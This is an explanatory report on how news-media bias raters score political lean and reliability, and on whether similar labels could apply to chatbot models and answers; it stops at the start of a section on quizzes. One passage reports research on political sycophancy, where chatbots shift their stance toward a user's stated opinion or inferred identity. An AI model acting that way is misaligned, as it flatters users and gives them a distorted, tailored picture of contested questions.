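# News-media bias ratings as a precedent for labeling the value lean of chatbot answers

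## What news ratings are and why chatbots invite the same idea

A media bias rating is a judgment of where a news source falls between the political left and right. Several American organizations publish these ratings, and some also rate how trustworthy the source is. Readers see the ratings as a colored chart, a word beside a headline or a score in a browser extension. The public is receptive to such ratings. *Bias Busters* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review feature on the rating business, cites a 2024 poll in which 77 percent of US adults said news organizations tend to favor one side.

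AI chatbots have since become a news source too, though still a minor one. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2 percent of US adults said they often get news from chatbots and 7 percent said they sometimes do. People also ask chatbots about political controversies, and *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which many models showed clear political leanings. Raters could therefore label chatbots as they do newspapers, or even label each answer a chatbot gives. Whether that would help anyone depends on what news labels do for readers and on how much a chatbot resembles a newspaper.

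### The main raters

John Gable and Scott McDonald started AllSides in 2012, according to AllSides' *Ownership Information*. The company rates news sources as Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right, using staff reviews and surveys of ordinary readers. Its *Media Bias Ratings* page now covers more than 2,400 sources and lists CNN's website as Lean Left, Reuters as Center and Newsmax as Right.

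Media Bias/Fact Check began in late 2015 as a free WordPress site run by one man, Dave Van Zandt, who still makes the final decision on every rating. The site's *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven* reports that it covers more than 11,000 sources. It rates each source separately for political bias, factual reporting and overall credibility.

Vanessa Otero, then a patent attorney in Denver, drew the first Media Bias Chart in 2016 after watching Facebook friends fight over which sources were legitimate. She turned the hobby into a company, Ad Fontes Media, in 2018, according to the company's *About The Founder*. The chart plots political bias on the horizontal axis and reliability on the vertical axis. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* reports that panels of analysts have fully rated more than 4,770 sources, including podcasts and television programs.

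NewsGuard also dates from 2018. Its founders, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, came from journalism and publishing, and they hired journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. A write-up called a Nutrition Label explains each score. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-fail criteria, among them correcting errors and disclosing ownership. A site's opinions do not affect its score.

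### Lean and reliability

These services measure political lean, reliability or both. Political lean is where a text or source falls on a left-right scale, and it does not indicate accuracy. Reliability is how well a source keeps to standards of accuracy, correction and disclosure. AllSides rates only lean, NewsGuard rates only reliability, and Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check rate both.

Outlets with similar bias scores from Ad Fontes Media can have very different reliability scores. Ad Fontes Media's *Reuters Bias and Reliability* gives the news agency a bias score of −1.39, on a scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right), and a reliability score of 44.95 out of 64, where anything above 36 is generally good. Ad Fontes Media's *National Enquirer Bias and Reliability* gives the supermarket tabloid a bias score of 2.03 and a reliability score of 15.48, well inside the range the company considers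 problematic. Both outlets are labeled "Middle" for bias, so a reader who saw only that label would not know that their reliability scores differ.

The *National Enquirer* probably sits in the middle because most of the sample articles on the page are celebrity gossip, and the analysts scored most of those at exactly zero. In its entry on the paper, Media Bias/Fact Check puts it firmly on the right, citing its choice of political stories, especially those about Donald Trump. Both raters consider the paper unreliable.

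An outlet can also reach the middle by publishing strongly partisan material from both directions. Otero, writing in Poynter (2023), explained that the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* sits near the center of her chart because its strongly right-biased and strongly left-biased episodes cancel out. The Wall Street Journal lies slightly further from the center than the podcast but scores far higher on reliability. AllSides has a similar problem with its Center rating, which means only that a source does not predictably tilt either way. AllSides declines to judge accuracy at all because, it wrote in *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019), doing so would make it a "Ministry of Truth".

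The same distinction applies to chatbots, and some evaluators already observe it. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to political and current-events questions separately for source quality, accuracy and neutral framing. The four leading models tested had different weak points, which a single grade would have obscured. NewsGuard assesses chatbots, as it does news outlets, for reliability but not lean. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests how often 11 chatbots repeat false claims in the news, and in January the rate was above 28 percent.

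### What can carry a rating

A rater has to decide whether to rate a whole outlet, one section of it, or a single article. AllSides, for example, rates the New York Times' news pages Lean Left and its opinion pages Left.

NewsGuard chose to rate outlets rather than individual articles because there were few enough outlets for people to review. Brill, in *NewsGuard's Story*, recalls that investors doubted humans could ever rate enough of the internet. He and Crovitz had data showing that about 2,800 news and information sites accounted for 95 percent of online engagement with such sites in the United States, and they estimated that about thirty journalists could rate them in about a year. The founders knew the drawback of this approach was that a mistaken article in a careful newspaper would still appear under the newspaper's high score.

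Ad Fontes rates individual articles and averages those ratings into an outlet score, which hides the differences between articles. The 25 recent Reuters articles on its page have bias scores from −8.67 to +0.67, so the article someone is reading may differ somewhat from the outlet's score.

A chatbot model is roughly equivalent to a news outlet, and an answer is roughly equivalent to an article. A per-model rating is one score for a chatbot model, computed over many test questions. A per-answer label is a lean indicator computed for one chatbot answer and shown with it. Brill's arithmetic gives very different results for the two. A small staff can test all the widely used chatbots because there are only a handful. But an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks a question, and usually only that person reads it. No panel of analysts could rate each answer before the user reads it, so software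 would have to produce the per-answer labels.

News raters disagree about whether to use AI in their ratings. Ad Fontes uses only human ratings in its public chart, but it also sells businesses a daily feed of article scores that people and AI produce together. Media Bias/Fact Check refuses to use AI for any part of a rating, arguing that automated systems cannot consistently interpret context, omission or editorial intent.

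### How a lean label is supposed to work

Every lean label rests on a theory of change, an account of how showing the label leads to the result the rater wants. AllSides's theory, as Julie Mastrine described it to Poynter (2021), is that everyone has a bias and that this is fine, but an outlet does harm when it hides its bias, because readers who don't know where a story is coming from can't evaluate it critically. AllSides expects readers who know outlets' leanings to resist manipulation and put together a balanced diet of news.

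The idea is that a reader learns the lean from the label, discounts the text accordingly, and then looks for other views. Each of these is a prediction about behavior, and each could fail even if the others held.

Readers must notice, understand and believe a label to learn an outlet's lean from it. Tim Groeling, a communications professor at UCLA, doubted in the same Poynter article that most people would make the effort to consult a chart, because they do not care enough about news. Those who do may misread it. Complaints about Center ratings are among the most common feedback AllSides receives, because people take "Center" for an endorsement. An experimenter can test whether readers learn the lean from a label by showing it to a random half of a group and then asking everyone where the outlet stands.

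Discounting is harder to get right because nobody has said how much readers should discount. A "Lean Left" label on a story does not show which sentences are slanted, or whether any are. A reader might dismiss an accurate report because of its label, or trust a report too much because its label is good. Kelly McBride, a journalism ethicist at Poynter, worried that charts would give some consumers "a false level of faith". The test is to give people the same article with and without the label and measure how much the article changes their beliefs. If readers discount only the other side's outlets, the label's effect will differ between partisans.

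The last step may be the weakest, because a label that helps a conservative find a liberal source works just as well for avoiding one. Lean labels could therefore make it easier for people to choose sources or texts that agree with what they already think, which researchers call selective exposure. Clicks are better evidence of how people use the labels than surveys are, since people may well overstate their interest in opposing views.

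Ratings can also have effects when readers don't use them. Otero told Poynter that advertisers could use them to pull money out of fringe sites. Similarly, a chatbot rating that no user ever looked at might still influence a developer who wants a better score or a school district choosing which product to buy.

### How a chatbot differs from an outlet

A search engine returns a list of sources, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether this would narrow or distort what voters know. It found that 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* also reports randomized trials with 2,858 people, in which those who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine.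 NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search results did.

Those findings concern accuracy and leave the question of lean open. A single answer removes the rival source one line further down the page, so a chatbot user who wants another view has to ask for it. Most chatbots will set out the opposing case on request, which no newspaper does. The last step of the theory could therefore be easier with a chatbot than with a newspaper, provided the user thinks to take it.

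Chatbot answers also lack a byline, though they have a company behind them. NewsGuard gives a site five points for naming its writers, five for disclosing who is in charge, and 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion. Newspaper readers can use these signs to judge an article without a rater's help. A chatbot answer has no heading to mark it as opinion, and if it is wrong, a correction will rarely reach someone who read it last week. The case for a label is stronger because readers have less else to go on, but raters also lack much of what they inspect in news.

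A harder problem for any rating is that a chatbot's answers can change with the reader, while everyone who opens the same Reuters story sees the same words. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sums up recent research showing that a chatbot's apparent political stance can shift with the format of the question, its framing and what information the model has or infers about the person asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a user can cause such a shift. The user may state an opinion and the model's answers move toward it, or the user may mention only an identity, from which the model infers an opinion and moves toward that.

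The drift can outlast a conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to give it statements on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination that were typical of either a Republican or a Democratic voter. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. More of the answers given to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local", and more of those given to the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global". This was a small qualitative study of a model now well out of date, and chance accounts for some of the variation. Still, it raises the question of whose answers a per-model rating describes, since a rater testing from a blank account doesn't see the personalized answers that many regular users get.

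Chatbot ratings can also go out of date faster than news ratings. AllSides and Ad Fontes revise their ratings as outlets drift, but an outlet seldom changes overnight. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored successive models on whether they treat politically opposed prompts with matching tone and helpfulness. GPT-5 scored 64.7 percent, GPT-5.1 52.1 and GPT-5.2 43.0. OpenAI released all three between August and December 2025, so anyone relying on the August score in December would have been badly misinformed about ChatGPT, even though the product's name had not changed. GPT-5.5 later scored 57.2 percent.

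Old models also become unavailable, whereas old newspapers stay in the archive. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of xAI's Grok and noted that the earlier one, Grok 3, can no longer be queried, so nobody can check a rating of it. The comparison also shows that similar averages can hide differences between models. With refusals counted as neutral, the two releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72 on a scale where 5 is neutral, but they differed in which users they would answer and in what they told them.

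### Wider than left and right

News raters use a left-right scale. For chatbots, the broader notion is value lean, the tendency to favor some values or positions over others on contested questions. Value lean includes political lean.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a city should make adults wear bicycle helmets. One answer might begin with head injuries and hospital costs, and raise personal choice near the end as an objection to rebut. Another might begin with an adult's right to take risks, and treat the injury figures only as a reason to inform the public better. The first favors public health and the second individual liberty. Neither is clearly the Democratic or the Republican position, and a panel scoring political bias could reasonably give both a zero. But the chatbot may favor the same value each time that person asks about alcohol, diet, vaccines or sunbeds, and a left-right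 label would not show this pattern.

The scale can miss strong views even on party-political subjects. AllSides says a commentator who favors both gun ownership and universal healthcare may be rated Center. Henry Brechter, its editor in chief, told CJR that the present system feels "too confined to the left/right binary", and his team is building an AI tool to lay out perhaps ten positions on a subject. The scale is also national. Ad Fontes defines its axis by the US political spectrum, which suits American outlets with American readers. But chatbot companies serve the same model in many countries, and universal healthcare, a left-wing cause in the United States, has the support of all the main parties in Britain.

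One great advantage of "left" and "right" is that American readers already know what the words mean. A label showing whether an answer favors liberty or public health would need explaining, and someone would have to decide which of the many conflicts between values to label.

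## How news raters score lean and reliability

News raters have had to decide who should judge an outlet, what the judges should look for and how to combine their judgments into one number. AllSides averages the opinions of people with different politics. Ad Fontes trains analysts to apply a common scheme, NewsGuard uses a checklist, and Media Bias/Fact Check fills in a scoring sheet under one editor's supervision.

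### Averaging opinions at AllSides

AllSides holds that bias is subjective and that no accurate measure of it exists. It therefore tries to find out how Americans across the political spectrum see an outlet, mainly through editorial reviews and blind surveys.

An AllSides editorial review uses six to nine panelists, with equal numbers from the left, center and right according to a quiz on their own views. AllSides says each panelist first reads the outlet alone, looking at the homepage, wording, photos, choice of stories and omissions, and privately decides how biased it is. The panelists then meet and explain what they saw, and some change their minds. Finally, each panelist rates the outlet from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). AllSides averages the ratings within the left, center and right groups and then averages the three results.

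Scores from −0.99 to +0.99 count as Center. Lean Left and Lean Right begin 1 point from zero, and Left and Right begin 3 points from zero. The panel can replace the calculated score if everyone present agrees on a different one, so the decimals suggest more precision than the process has.

Panelists get no scoring sheet. AllSides argues that a sheet hides its own bias in the weights it gives to different features. A story might have a neutral photo, scoring 0 out of 10 for bias, and a wildly slanted headline, scoring 8. The average is 4, or moderate bias, though most readers would judge the story by its headline. This is a good argument against simple averaging but a weaker one against scoring sheets, since a rater can record each feature and still judge the whole separately. Having no sheet also makes it harder to find out why two panelists disagree.

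The other main method is blind rating, in which people rate text without knowing which outlet wrote it. *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey Results* (Mastrine, Weinzierl and Gable, 2023) describes a survey of 1,125 people on five outlets. For each outlet, AllSides took ten prominent headlines and the first 100 to 150 words of two articles, and removed names, logos and photos. Respondents first saw coverage of one topic from Occupy Democrats, Voice of America and The Daily Wire, to give them a sense of the range from left to right. They then placed each outlet on an 11-point scale.

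AllSides averages the answers within each of five political groups and then averages the five results, a step it calls normalization. The sample contained 320 people who called themselves Center and only 101 who called themselves Right, so a plain average would have given the Center group about three times the weight of the Right group. For the business channel CNBC, the group averages from left to right were −0.07, −0.99, −1.10, −2.00 and −2.59, which gives −1.35, or Lean Left. The Left group's answers alone would have put CNBC almost exactly in the center.

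Normalization corrects for the size of each group but not for who joined it. AllSides recruited all the raters through its emails and homepage, and conservatives who follow a company that rates media bias may judge the news differently from other conservatives.

AllSides compared the blind results with its existing ratings and then sent four of the five outlets to editorial review.

| Outlet | Blind score | Category of that score | Rating before | Rating after |
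|---|---|---|---|---|
| One America News | +2.06 | Lean Right | Right | Right |
| Fox News | +3.01 | Right | Right | Right |
| CNN | −0.67 | Center | Left | Lean Left |
| CNBC | −1.35 | Lean Left | Center | Center |
| Axios | −2.35 | Lean Left | Center | Lean Left |

The blind survey score fell outside the outlet's existing bias category for four of the five outlets, and outside its final category for three. For One America News and CNBC, a panel of three reviewers outweighed several hundred readers, even though Mastrine and colleagues call the blind survey their most robust method. AllSides has reasons not to follow the survey automatically. Twelve short items from a few days in January are a small sample, and readers who see no photos or homepage can't judge what an outlet chooses to display. The five outlets' ratings may also have been unusually contested, since reader complaints help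 decide which outlets AllSides tests.

AllSides has no formula for combining the two methods. Mastrine told Poynter (2021) that they usually carry about equal weight and that the editorial review sometimes carries more. AllSides also publishes a confidence level for each rating and lowers it when the methods disagree or when it has applied only one. Visitors can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but the votes can only prompt a new review. Voters see the outlet's name and current rating, and AllSides doesn't balance the pool of voters by political leaning.

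### Three analysts and one article

Ad Fontes rates an outlet by scoring individual articles. Over several weeks, its staff pick the stories the outlet displays most prominently, at least 15 for a website. If the scores vary widely, the staff add more stories until the overall score stabilizes.

Three analysts rate each article, one from the left, one from the center and one from the right. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Von Wald and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company sorts them. Analysts score their own views on 18 policy issues, from −2 for decidedly left to +2 for decidedly right. Those whose totals are more than 10 points from zero are classed as left- or right-leaning, and those less than 4 points from zero as centrists. For totals in between, the company relies mostly on how the analysts describe themselves. Analysts also classify one another's politics as a check.

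For bias, they consider three factors:

- political position, meaning how far the article advocates a policy or a politician
- language, meaning the terms it uses for issues and opponents
- comparison, meaning bias through the choice of topic or through omission, which analysts can judge better when they have seen what other outlets ran that day

For reliability, the raters consider whether the article presents fact, analysis or opinion, whether its claims are true, and whether the headline and images match the story. Fact reporting scores from 48 to 64, analysis from 32 to 48 and opinion from 24 to 32. An opinion column with no errors therefore scores below a routine news report, and an outlet that publishes many columns will look less reliable than one that publishes few.

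The analysts see each article as it appeared online, with the outlet's name on it. Otero told Poynter that this is because nobody encounters news blind. That is true of readers, but an analyst who expects slant from Fox News may find more of it than the text contains. AllSides's blind survey avoids this problem but leaves out photos and layout.

Each analyst reads the article and scores it alone, giving one overall number for bias and one for reliability. Analysts use sliders for the separate factors to guide their decisions, and they have to write down their reasons and cite the text. A facilitator displays everyone's scores. If all three analysts' scores lie within an eight-point range on both scales, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts explain their scores and may change them. If the scores still fall outside that range, a second panel reviews the article.

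In an example with invented numbers, an article reports that a city council has voted to cap rents. The left-leaning analyst gives it a bias score of −3, the centrist −8 and the right-leaning analyst −15. Their reliability scores of 41, 39 and 36 are close enough, but their bias scores span 12 points, so they have to discuss them. The right-leaning analyst points out that the article quotes three tenants and no landlord. The left-leaning analyst had missed this and moves to −7. The centrist notes that the phrase "greedy landlords", which had annoyed the right-leaning analyst, is in a quotation, and the right-leaning analyst moves to −13. The scores are now −7, −8 and −13, a range of six points, and the article's bias score is their average, −9.3.

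Before the discussion, the article's average score was −8.7. The discussion barely changed the average but halved the range. The conservative had at first scored the article five times as far from zero as the liberal had, but anyone who saw only the final scores would conclude that the liberal, the centrist and the conservative had read it in much the same way.

### What 99 percent agreement means

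The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit* reported that Otero claimed her three reviewers agree on a single score 99 percent of the time. The article treated this as suspicious for people of such different politics. In Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, Otero called that a mischaracterization. She wrote that her analysts' scores fall within the eight-point range 99 percent of the time, and that they discuss an article to reach that agreement.

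Even the corrected figure doesn't show how often analysts agree independently. Otero and colleagues put the standard deviation between analysts, a measure of their typical spread, at about three points. If three people scored an article independently with that spread, and their scores followed a bell curve, they would land within eight points of one another about 86 percent of the time on one scale, and about 73 percent of the time on both if the two scales varied separately. These are rough estimates, partly because many articles have no politics in them and everyone will score those near zero, which raises agreement. But if the three points describe scores after discussion, the first scores were further apart.

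Discussion can raise agreement for good or bad reasons. An analyst who has overlooked a quotation should change the score, but an analyst may also give way because the other two agree or because holding out would send the article to a second panel. The final scores look the same in both cases. Discussion also makes averaging less useful, because averaging tends to cancel out independent mistakes but not a mistake that one analyst has talked the others into.

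Training and selection also favor agreement, because Ad Fontes counts a trainee's scores only once the trainee rarely produces outliers. Otero sees the agreement as a sign that the ratings are valid, since more than 65 analysts from across the political spectrum had by then reached similar results with the same method. It is good evidence that people of different politics can learn the scheme and apply it consistently, but they would also agree if the scheme put the center in the wrong place.

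The simplest remedy would be to publish the first scores. AllSides has moved some way toward this with a new kind of editorial review, which it introduced mainly to work faster (AllSides, 2026). Six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven full articles, drawn at random from several days of an outlet's homepage, without group discussion. In the first such review, all six placed the political site The Bulwark on the left. Four rated it Left on average, and the other two, one from the left and one from the center, rated it Lean Left.

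Disagreement among raters would affect a label on a single chatbot answer more than it affects a news outlet's score. When three analysts differ over one article, the outlet's score changes little because it also draws on at least 14 other articles. A per-answer label would describe only one text, so there would be no other texts to offset its raters' disagreement.

### Checklists and scoring sheets

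At NewsGuard, one journalist, rather than a politically balanced panel, assesses a site against nine criteria and drafts its Nutrition Label. Editors, including the company's two chief executives, then review it. The criteria add up to 100 points. The most points, 22, are for not publishing a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content. Gathering and presenting information responsibly is worth 18 points, avoiding deceptive headlines is worth 10, and disclosing ownership and labeling advertising are worth 7.5 each. The remaining 35 points are for correcting errors, separating news from opinion, naming those in charge and naming writers.

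NewsGuard gives a site all of a criterion's points or none. It concedes that this can make scores less precise but considers partial credit unworkable when people are rating thousands of sites. The rule has some odd results. A site that publishes falsehoods will probably fail the first two criteria together, because failing the first is one of the listed reasons for failing the second. If it passed the other seven, it would score 60 and be described as "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably fail on corrections too. NewsGuard expects to find at least one published correction a year, so on a strict reading even a small site that made no mistakes could lose 12.5 points.

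Before publishing a failing mark, NewsGuard contacts the site for comment and includes any reply in the Nutrition Label. Publishers can then correct a factual mistake before readers see it, or improve their practices. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved theirs after dealing with its analysts. AllSides and Ad Fontes have no equivalent step before publication, perhaps because an outlet can add a corrections page more easily than it can change its political lean.

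Media Bias/Fact Check has used a numerical scoring sheet since January 2025. A reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five news stories and scores the outlet from −10 to +10 in four categories. Economic ideology and social values count for 35 percent each, and balance in news reporting and bias in editorials count for 15 percent each, so the positions an outlet favors affect its score far more than whether its news stories present both sides. In the site's example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news balance and 0 on editorials. The weighted total is about −4.3, or Left-Center, and more than half of it comes from social values.

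The factual score also has four parts: failed fact checks (40 percent), sourcing (25 percent), transparency (25 percent) and one-sidedness (10 percent). Media Bias/Fact Check then combines factual reporting, bias and other features into a credibility rating, which gives three points for bias to outlets near the center and one point to outlets on the left or right. This rating therefore mixes lean with reliability, and a partisan magazine with a spotless factual record scores lower on credibility than an equally accurate centrist one. Anyone who used this rating to test whether partisan outlets are less credible would find that they are, partly because the formula gives them fewer points for their bias.

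Researchers rely heavily on Media Bias/Fact Check, which cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that mention it. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) criticizes the site for, among other things, never explaining why it chose the political topics it uses to judge bias. The scoring sheet answers part of the criticism by making the weights public, but it doesn't explain why economics should count for 35 percent and news balance for 15.

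### How far the raters agree with one another

Raters with such different methods mostly agree on reliability, which gives each method some credibility. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 websites. The sets included NewsGuard, Ad Fontes, Media Bias/Fact Check and a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. After the researchers statistically estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying dimension accounted for 68 percent of the variation.

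There are two reasons to discount this agreement a little. First, one of the six sets, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already marked as having low credibility, so those two are not independent. Second, the websites ranged from Reuters to Natural News. Almost any sensible method will rank Reuters higher, and such easy cases raise the correlation. Agreement on the many outlets in between is harder to reach and more useful to a reader.

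Individual sites show both patterns. Lin and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Fox News got similar scores from all four sources, with 0.57 from NewsGuard, 0.58 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.61 from Ad Fontes and 0.48 from the fact-checkers. The Chicago Tribune got 0.92, 0.83 and 0.90 from the three rating services, but 0.58 from the fact-checkers. The left-wing site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers rated how much they trusted each site, which may produce lower scores than rating sites against a list of criteria.

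Raters can also agree on how sites rank but disagree about which are reliable enough. Many researchers follow NewsGuard in treating a score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. With that cutoff on the rescaled ratings, 80 percent of the sites the fact-checkers rated would fail, but only 29 percent of those in the Ad Fontes set. Much of the gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. Even so, a "reliable" or "unreliable" label based on a score would depend heavily on the cutoff.

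Comparisons of lean ratings are smaller. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) makes one in passing. An annotator scored 15 articles from each of eight outlets on a scale from −5 to +5. The outlet averages correlated at 0.93 with Ad Fontes's ratings and at 0.92 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, which had numerical scores for only seven of the outlets. With so few outlets, putting the clearly left-wing and clearly right-wing ones in the right order is enough to produce correlations this high. Less formally, Media Bias/Fact Check judges Ad Fontes's chart in *Ad Fontes Media* to be "within the ballpark" of its own ratings, with outlets usually on the correct side.

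Raters therefore probably agree more on which side of center an outlet falls than on how far from center it is. Even AllSides's own two methods produced different categories for CNBC, and also for One America News. Ordinary readers disagree much more. In the blind survey, 43 percent placed CNN's text left of center, 34 percent exactly at the center and 24 percent to the right of it. The published average of −0.67 fairly summarizes those answers, but few respondents held the opinion it describes.

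### Measuring audiences and words instead

Academic researchers often avoid panels. One alternative is to infer an outlet's lean from its readers. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic did this in 2015 with Facebook users who had stated their politics on their profiles. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) explains that the method rates an outlet by its popularity with the left or the right. *Using Facebook data to predict the 2016 U.S. presidential election* takes a similar approach but infers users' politics from the politicians they like, then calculates the share of each outlet's users who favor Republicans.

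Audience measures can cover thousands of outlets with little work, and nobody has to decide whether a sentence is slanted. They also work outside the United States. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* applied one to web-browsing records from several countries, covering 556 news sites. But readers can choose an outlet for reasons other than politics. If a conservative town has one newspaper, most of its readers will be conservative whatever the paper prints. For this reason, AllSides does not use audience data and rates only content. *Media ownership and ideological slant*, a study of Australian newspapers, used a better measure that required a survey. It asked 1,025 people whether they read a paper because it matched their views, and counted only those who did.

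The political makeup of a news site's audience can indicate the site's quality as well as its lean. Nieman Lab describes research that used the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans and NewsGuard's scores to study 3,765 news sites. The researchers argue that a politically mixed audience should count in a site's favor.

The other method is to count words. In 2010, Gentzkow and Shapiro identified phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other and measured how often newspapers used them. Republicans, for instance, said "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". Newspapers that favored the Republican phrases counted as right-leaning. The resulting scores matched the politics of the zip codes where the newspapers circulated.

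Anyone can repeat a word count and get the same answer, which can't be guaranteed with a panel of raters. But a word count detects only the slant that shows up in vocabulary. It would miss the slant of a newspaper that ignored every scandal in one party and reported all those in the other in neutral language. An article that quotes a senator saying "death tax" in order to criticize him would count as evidence that the paper is conservative. Phrases also go out of fashion, so somebody has to keep updating the list.

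An outlet's rating can depend on the method used. The Facebook study reports that earlier measurements of media slant placed the Wall Street Journal among the centrists, with ABC News and USA Today. Ad Fontes rates it as leaning right, largely because of its opinion pages, and both placements may be correct for what they measured.

Audience measures are little help in rating chatbots. Even if most of a chatbot's users were Democrats, that would not be evidence of a lean in its answers, particularly since many people use it for spreadsheets and recipes. Word counts would be easier to apply because they need only text.

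### Where the center lies

Each of these methods needs a zero point, and the raters put it in different places. Ad Fontes bases its scale on the positions of elected officials in the United States. According to Otero and colleagues, the positions of the main parties' typical leaders mark the line between "Strong" and "Hyper-Partisan" on each side, and "Most Extreme" begins at the positions of the most extreme relevant officials. The middle of the scale includes articles with little bias, articles that balance opposing biases, and articles that argue for a centrist position.

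Because the scale is tied to politicians' positions, it moves when those positions change. Republican leaders mostly favored free trade for decades, then came to favor tariffs under Donald Trump, so an old editorial for free trade that once matched the Republican position no longer does. Ad Fontes treats its bias scores as descriptions of current politics, not timeless measures, and has begun to retire scores more than five years old. The company has also changed the scale's categories. *Ad Fontes Media's Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021) describes an axis with seven categories, on which party leaders marked the line between "Skews" and "Hyper-Partisan". By 2024 the axis had nine, with "Strong" between those two. Anyone comparing an outlet's category across those years would have to check whether the outlet or the boundary had moved.

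AllSides places the center where Americans on average perceive it, giving equal weight to people who call themselves left, center and right. The center therefore shifts as people change what they mean by those words. The Bulwark may be an example. Conservatives opposed to Trump founded the site, and AllSides used to rate it Lean Right. The December 2025 review scored it −3.57, which is Left, three categories from its old rating. The articles reviewers picked out as left-leaning attacked Trump's security strategy, his immigration policy and his habit of dozing off in cabinet meetings. The site's content may well have changed, but the result also suggests that reviewers now treat opposition to Trump as left-wing, whatever the writer thinks about taxes or abortion.

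AllSides and Ad Fontes both choose to give the left, center and right one third each of their panels. If the country had twice as many conservatives as liberals, the average rating from all citizens would differ from the panel's. Ratings also depend on who is selected within each third. AllSides acknowledges that its panel might include a moderate Democrat but no progressive, or a traditional conservative but no libertarian.

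Media Bias/Fact Check anchors its economic scale to doctrines, from communism at −10 to radical laissez-faire at +10, with a mixed-market economy at zero. Such a scale should drift less when parties change their positions, but the site still describes its method as primarily tailored to American politics. An imaginary Danish newspaper that supports the country's welfare state, as most Danish parties do, would score −5 on this scale, because the site's definitions class that position as social democracy. If the paper is also mildly progressive on social questions, at −2.5, and its news and editorials are perfectly balanced, its total is about −2.6 and it is rated Left-Center, even though it might be the most centrist paper in Denmark.

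American ratings have limits when researchers apply them abroad. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used AllSides ratings and noted that the ratings for the BBC, the Guardian and Al Jazeera reflect how people in the United States perceive those outlets. Many outlets also have no rating. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) looked up the outlets that appeared in search results in three countries. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for 951 of 3,082 British and American outlets, and for so few Brazilian ones that the study left Brazil out of its analysis of political bias.

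In countries with many parties, a single left-right scale may be unsuitable. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, a study of Austrian media, asked about 3,000 people how likely they were ever to vote for each party and averaged the answers of each newspaper's readers, which gave every outlet a separate score for each party. The far-right Freedom Party, for instance, scored much higher among readers of the tabloids than among other readers. A single left-right number would lose this detail, but a full set of party scores is too complicated to print beside a headline.

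### What the outlet score leaves out

In the last step, Ad Fontes combines article scores into one score for the outlet. It gives extra weight to articles with a reliability score below 24 and to articles far from the political center, but keeps the exact formula secret. Otero and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that an outlet that fabricates even 5 percent of its stories is highly unreliable, however good the rest are.

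The argument is convincing for fabrication but less so for bias. If an outlet has 16 articles at 0 and four opinion pieces at +20, its plain average is +4, inside Ad Fontes's middle band of −6 to +6. Counting the opinion pieces double raises the average to +6.7, so the outlet is rated as leaning right even though 16 of its 20 articles show no lean. Something like this happens to the Wall Street Journal. Otero told Poynter that her analysts found little bias in most of the paper's articles, but that a few with strong or hyperpartisan bias moved its overall rating to the right.

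The choice of articles has a similar effect. Ad Fontes samples the most prominent stories because they reach the most people, and it notes that publishers often promote their most opinionated work. The score therefore describes what a homepage visitor is likely to see, and someone who arrives from a search engine to read about zoning may see something quite different.

AllSides rates opinion pages separately. The editorial board counts for about 60 percent of the rating and the individual columnists for the rest, so a conservative columnist at the New York Times appears on an opinion page rated Left.

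A site-wide reliability score can be too high for a poor article in a good newspaper, as NewsGuard's founders knew, and too low for a good article on a poor site. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often republish Associated Press stories. A reader who trusted the site's rating would reject a story that the same rater would have recommended on the AP's own site.

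## How a whole chatbot model is scored for lean

A chatbot produces text only in reply to a prompt, so a rater has to write the questions as well as judge the answers. Testers have given models political quizzes, asked them to argue opposite sides of an issue, and asked them ordinary questions about policy and the news. Testers also disagree about what counts as bias, so one company's models can look balanced in one test and slanted in another.

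### Quizzes and parliamentary votes

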